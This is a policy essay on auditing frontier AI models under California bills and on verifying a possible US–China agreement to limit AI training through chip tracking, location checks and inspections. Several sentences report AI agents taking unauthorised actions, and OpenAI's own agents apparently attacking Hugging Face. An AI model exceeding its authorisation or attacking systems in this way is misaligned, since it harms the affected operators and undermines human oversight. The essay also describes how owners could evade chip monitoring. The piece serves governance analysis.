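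Auditors also need enough access to support even these limited claims. According to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, METR had only "limited access" to information about OpenAI's o3 model, which made its test results hard to interpret. If a law requires an audit but gives the auditor no right to the logs, the developer can decide how much the auditor is able to find.

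### Who chooses and pays the auditor

CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them. This is one person's testimony and doesn't show that any auditor has changed a finding, but it comes from inside an organisation that does this work.

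SB 813 lets verifiers accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prohibits an explicit bargain, but a verifier may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. Suppose an auditor earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for ten years. If reporting a serious fault makes it 20 percentage points more likely to lose the contract immediately, reporting has an expected cost of $10 million. If an auditor that stays silent has only a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be above $200 million to outweigh that cost. The law shouldn't depend on auditors reporting faults against their financial interest, even though many would.

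This pressure is likely to be worse in AI than in accounting. A large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can lose one without much harm, while an auditor that specializes in frontier models may have only three or four possible clients.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, and published it in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely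 that a factory had complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

California's advisers want the state to consider assigning verifiers in the same way, and the experiment is a strong reason to do it. But the experiment changed several things at once, so assignment alone might achieve less. Its repeated measurements were possible because two competent people with the same instrument should get about the same reading from a chimney. Two honest AI auditors can disagree about a model just because they used different prompts. The state could still ask a second verifier to repeat part of each assessment and use the disagreements to identify unreliable tests.

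It is harder to restrict staff from moving between auditors and developers. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids them to seek or accept such a job only while they are working on the audit, though it also bans relationships that would impair their independence. This is a weak rule, because an auditor can apply for a job with the company as soon as the audit ends. But many of the people able to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and a strict ban would leave very few auditors. A 12-month restriction could apply first to the people who lead audits, then to others as the profession grows.

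### Learning by doing the work early

The case for starting before the tests are ready is that auditors will learn by using them. Training auditors takes years, and nobody will pay for it if there is no auditing work. AISI started without agreed tests, and three years later it was catching AI agents taking unauthorised actions.

Financial auditing also began with poor methods. In the 1930s, American law began requiring independent audits for companies that sold shares to the public. In 1938 investigators found that about $19 million of the $87 million in assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, didn't exist. Its auditors had followed normal practice, which didn't require them to check the stock in the warehouses. The profession made such checks standard the next year.

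This example supports starting early, since the profession corrected its methods quickly. But auditors missed the problem for several years, until a scandal exposed it. Practice improves auditors' judgement only when they find out which judgements were wrong. An auditor who wrongly approves an AI model might not find out for years, or might find out through a disaster. Reports of smaller incidents and near misses are therefore valuable to auditors as well as regulators. After each one, investigators should ask whether the last audit could have caught the problem, and publish the answer.

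SB 813 includes some ways to learn, such as requiring the agency to review its criteria regularly and hold working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Verifiers must also send the state an annual summary of their methods, but can remove trade secrets and security details. The November recommendations would give regulators unredacted findings, making it much easier to compare verifiers' work.

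The main danger of starting early is that people will trust the results too much. Under an early draft of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a recognised body had certified its model (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also to look for a lenient certifier. Legislators were right to drop the presumption, given how uncertain the tests still are.

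Audits of procedures, records and security are worth requiring now, because auditors already know how to do most of them and the work will train people for harder assessments. Test results should inform decisions about a model, but a pass shouldn't entitle a company to release the model. California should assign verifiers from the beginning, since companies and auditors will have more reason to resist a switch to assigned verifiers once they have established relationships.

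## International agreements that need verification methods not yet built

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI development, each would need its own way to check whether the other was complying. Arms control negotiators call this verification, and many of the methods it would need for AI are unfinished. An auditor shut out by an American developer can ask a court or a state agency for help, but no court can make either country open a data centre to the other's inspectors.

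### Why rivals want proof

A country that stops developing advanced AI while its rival secretly continues gives up the technology and then faces a rival that has it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. American companies face the same problem with each other. In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that industry leaders were coming to accept that a slowdown might be needed, but that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. Anthropic's commitments depend on its rivals' conduct for much the same reason.

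Suppose a secret programme is worth *G* to a government if nobody finds out, and costs it *P*, in sanctions for example, if somebody finds out in time. If *d* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when:

*d* × *P* > (1 − *d*) × *G*, or equivalently *d* > *G* / (*G* + *P*)

If a government values a lead in AI (*G*) as much as what it would lose from sanctions (*P*), a detection rate just above 50% is enough to deter it from running a secret programme. If *G* is nine times *P*, inspectors have to catch more than 90% of secret programmes. Politicians who expect AI to decide the balance of power put *G* very high, so they will want much better checking than they would for a trade agreement.

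Verification doesn't have to catch every violation. Paul Nitze, who advised President Reagan on arms control, considered it adequate if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This standard is demanding for AI because a developer can train a model in weeks or months and copy it in minutes.

Cold War negotiators often limited what they could see. The 1972 agreement on strategic missiles froze the number of launchers rather than warheads, because each side could count the other's silos by satellite. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature the same year, banned a whole class of weapons without inspections, and the Soviet Union then secretly built up a huge biological weapons programme. For AI, the closest equivalent to a countable silo is probably the specialised chip that developers use to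 train models.

### Chips, what they are doing, and hidden research

Inspectors would first have to know where the chips are. A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could track new chips from the factory. They could also find large data centres from satellite images and electricity use, but small clusters are much harder to find. The table gives rough figures for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, assuming that it runs at 40% of its rated speed and uses 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

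| Number of chips | Power needed | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours |

Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which a thousand chips hidden in an ordinary factory could reach within a month. Chips that companies have already bought are therefore a serious problem. If there were ten million of them worldwide and inspectors registered 99%, 100,000 would remain unregistered. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that tracking new chips isn't enough, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips.

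Software can help to verify a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message, and Nvidia built an optional version in 2025. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a message, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. The owner can't make the reply arrive sooner, only delay it. A government could use this method now to check a cooperative customer, but it is of little use against an owner who disconnects the chip, never installs the software or steals the chip's identity key.

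Inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips train new models and run existing ones, and an agreement might forbid only the training. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of it to check whether one snapshot led to the next. For this to work between rivals, the chip must resist tampering by its owner, and inspectors must be able to repeat the training without taking a copy of the model. Engineers have demonstrated parts of such a system, but none that two hostile governments could rely on. Scher and colleagues think methods for checking chips remotely are at an early stage and inspectors would at first need continuing physical access.

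Hidden research is the hardest to detect, because a better training algorithm may be a few pages of mathematics. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in three years the 16 chips in the table could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴-operation model in about ten weeks instead of five years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

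Governments can interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so monitoring them isn't hopeless. But AI agents are beginning to do some of the research. An inspector can notice when 200 well-known scientists stop publishing, but 200 copies of a model doing the same work would give no similar clue.

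### Signing before the instruments exist

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. They would rather have an agreement soon, with crude checking, than wait for better instruments. To keep the checking from being weak, they propose to make up for the missing technology with inspectors, spies and very low limits.

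The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of its executive council, and would then bring in other countries. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring to train a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but could train smaller models freely. The ban would start at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the agreement would ban training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

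Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify, and inspectors would check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. A country that broke the rules would face diplomatic pressure, sanctions and possibly other measures to disrupt its work. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems and agreed that their methods worked.

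Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI, impose costs on companies, give up the American lead, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They acknowledge that governments could misuse the monitoring against their own citizens, and that a country that openly left the agreement could start training almost immediately because it would still have its chips. If its chips had been destroyed, it might need a decade. They also admit that neither government has the political will to sign.

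Most importantly, Scher and colleagues concede that their plan depends on timing. It is designed to stop dangerous models from being trained, so it mostly leaves the use of existing models alone. If a model that could automate much of AI research already existed, inspectors would have to control what people did with it, which would be much more intrusive. They began circulating the plan in 2025. By July 2026, employees of the leading companies were warning that their employers might be close to automating AI research, so an agreement that mostly restricts training may soon be out of date.

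The plan usefully describes what a strict agreement would involve and gives officials something specific to criticise, but it is less convincing as an agreement to sign now. The low limits make up for poor detection only if inspectors find nearly all the chips, and the research restrictions rely heavily on intelligence services, even though each side would expect the other to try to deceive them. Scher and colleagues partly recognise this, since they also describe a staged version that begins with transparency and confidence-building measures.

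### Building the tools first

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced it the next day, when it had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatures. Signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence.

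The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the tools would be for use if a slowdown became necessary. People who disagree about whether to slow down can therefore all sign the letter. This helps explain the large number of signatures, but it also makes them poor evidence of support for an actual limit.

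The Institute for Progress's low-regret recommendations also include technology for checking agreements. This technology could have other uses. A reliable way to check a chip's location would help the United States enforce its existing export controls, and a chip that could prove what it had run would help a hospital check that a cloud company was handling its data properly.

Verification tools can also make an agreement easier to accept. Governments will resist inspections that reveal their best models or military work. From 2007, Britain and Norway worked on the same problem for nuclear weapons, developing a way for inspectors to check a warhead without learning its design. Their instrument measures the radiation behind a barrier and shows only whether the object passed. An AI equivalent might confirm that a data centre had not trained a model above the limit, without revealing anything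 else about its work.

As with response teams, a government could keep building verification tools and never adopt a limit. Each side might also distrust the other's tools, since a chip designed in California could contain a backdoor for American spies. Chinese engineers would need to help design the tools or at least be able to take them apart.

### Preparing a draft for the next crisis

Chatham House expects governments to agree on serious measures mainly after something has gone wrong. Its study of earlier emergencies found that crises tend to activate existing mechanisms rather than produce new ones. It therefore recommends that diplomats negotiate "off-the-shelf" agreements in quiet times and leave them unsigned until politicians want them.

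The main obligations, technical terms and outline of enforcement would be fixed in advance. Other parts would be modular, so governments could use the sections that fitted the crisis. Governments could also agree beforehand that crossing certain red lines, such as AI helping to design a biological weapon, would trigger threat reports or other protocols. International bodies could prepare without waiting for a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to cover market shocks caused by AI.

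Chatham House's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led draft had been ready for years, so negotiators could move quickly once governments were willing. The amendment is good evidence for writing drafts early but weak evidence about crises, because no sudden disaster produced it. The negotiators also had an easier task because they were adding to an existing treaty, the Montreal Protocol, which had reporting rules and a fund to help poorer countries comply, and because manufacturers already had substitutes for many uses.

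A crisis can also make cooperation harder. Chatham House points out that disputes over the origin of COVID-19 increased political division. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in two countries, each government might suspect the other of an attack. Finding the real cause could take time, as OpenAI needed a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The governments would need joint methods for tracing an incident before the crisis.

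Diplomats can produce an already drafted treaty in a day, but they can't build a register of ten million chips that quickly. Preparing for a crisis therefore includes building the tools in advance. Chatham House accepts this and recommends investing in chips that report how their owners are using them, and in other technologies that governance may need.

### What the nuclear test ban shows

In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that a worldwide network of stations could police a ban on nuclear tests. New American data soon suggested that underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and the negotiations stalled.

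The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave the United States and the Soviet Union a strong reason to cooperate. Within a year they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own equipment. They could not agree on underground tests because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Testing moved underground, and most of the nuclear tests in history took place after the 1963 treaty.

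The crisis thus produced only an agreement that existing methods could verify. The partial ban still greatly reduced radioactive fallout, so it was worth having. But it did little to stop the arms race, because governments could continue testing underground, which the treaty didn't cover. A limit on large training runs could similarly push developers towards better algorithms or giving existing models more computing power.

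In 1976 a Group of Scientific Experts began meeting in Geneva to design an international system for exchanging seismic data, although no comprehensive ban on nuclear tests was close. The group ran a trial in 1984 in which countries shared measurements from their stations, another in 1991 with full recordings, and a third from 1995 with a prototype data centre. When governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994, they had a tested design to build on, and they finished in 1996. The end of the Cold War created the political opportunity, but without the experts' work the negotiators would probably have spent much longer arguing about what seismologists could detect.

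The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has not entered into force because several of the 44 countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its monitoring stations already operate, and in 2006 they detected a North Korean test of less than one kiloton. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* credits the treaty with establishing a global norm against testing, but warns of new dangers to that norm. Good verification can therefore make a treaty more useful before it enters into force, though it doesn't guarantee ratification.

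The comparison between nuclear testing and AI fails in several ways. An explosion sends waves through the earth that a foreign station can record without permission, while a training run shows few outward signs except heat and electricity use. Seismologists in rival countries could also share most of their data without revealing weapon designs, but data centre records may contain a company's most valuable secrets.

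The physics of earthquakes also didn't change while the experts worked, but AI algorithms are improving. If they keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, an instrument designed to detect clusters of 1,000 chips would need to detect clusters of about 37 after three years. A government that discovered an illegal nuclear test could respond before the other side had built many new weapons, but discovering a secret AI project after it had produced a superintelligent system might be too late.

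The experts worked for 20 years, and AI negotiators are unlikely to have that long, which is a reason to start the technical work before anyone agrees on a limit. Negotiators should also test the tools on real data centres early, because the 1958 experts were too optimistic until they saw more data.

### The US–China dialogue

When American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese officials treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that the Chinese officials saw any proposed limit on a capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear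 weapons.

The Trump administration initially showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and both governments became alarmed by its hacking ability. This supports Chatham House's view that shocks create opportunities, though this shock was a demonstration of a model's abilities rather than a disaster.

The new dialogue first met in September, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the meeting, the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported. After Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the governments formally announced the dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements,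 which are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

The alert channel still needs rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would likely trigger an alert. He thinks both governments must first require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff. The United States has state reporting laws but no federal one, so it can't currently promise to pass on what its companies know.

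Bessent also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That comparison would be a natural place to begin work on verification, because inspectors can't enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities unless both sides measure those capabilities the same way.

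Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a state news agency report that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

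Compliance would be extremely difficult to monitor. An outsider watching a missile launch can't see whether an officer made the decision, approved a machine's recommendation without reading it, or played no part. Either military could also remove the human step with a software update. The understanding may still influence how both militaries write their procedures, but neither side can safely rely on it in a war.

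US export controls may preserve the American lead, but they also make a chip register harder to negotiate. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The controls give Chinese buyers a reason to hide their chips, and Chinese officials may suspect that any tracking system is another way to hold the country back. The controls also encourage China to manufacture its own chips, which outsiders could not track from the factory without Chinese help.

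The two governments also disagree about the proper forum. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, a position its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), while Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

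United Daily News reported that the next round of the dialogue was set for 27 November, but it is unclear whether it took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint technical group would be a realistic goal for that meeting, since it would not commit either side to limiting AI development, which they are unlikely to agree to there. The group could begin with a small trial in which engineers from both countries try to defeat the same location check on a few hundred older chips and publish how often they succeed.
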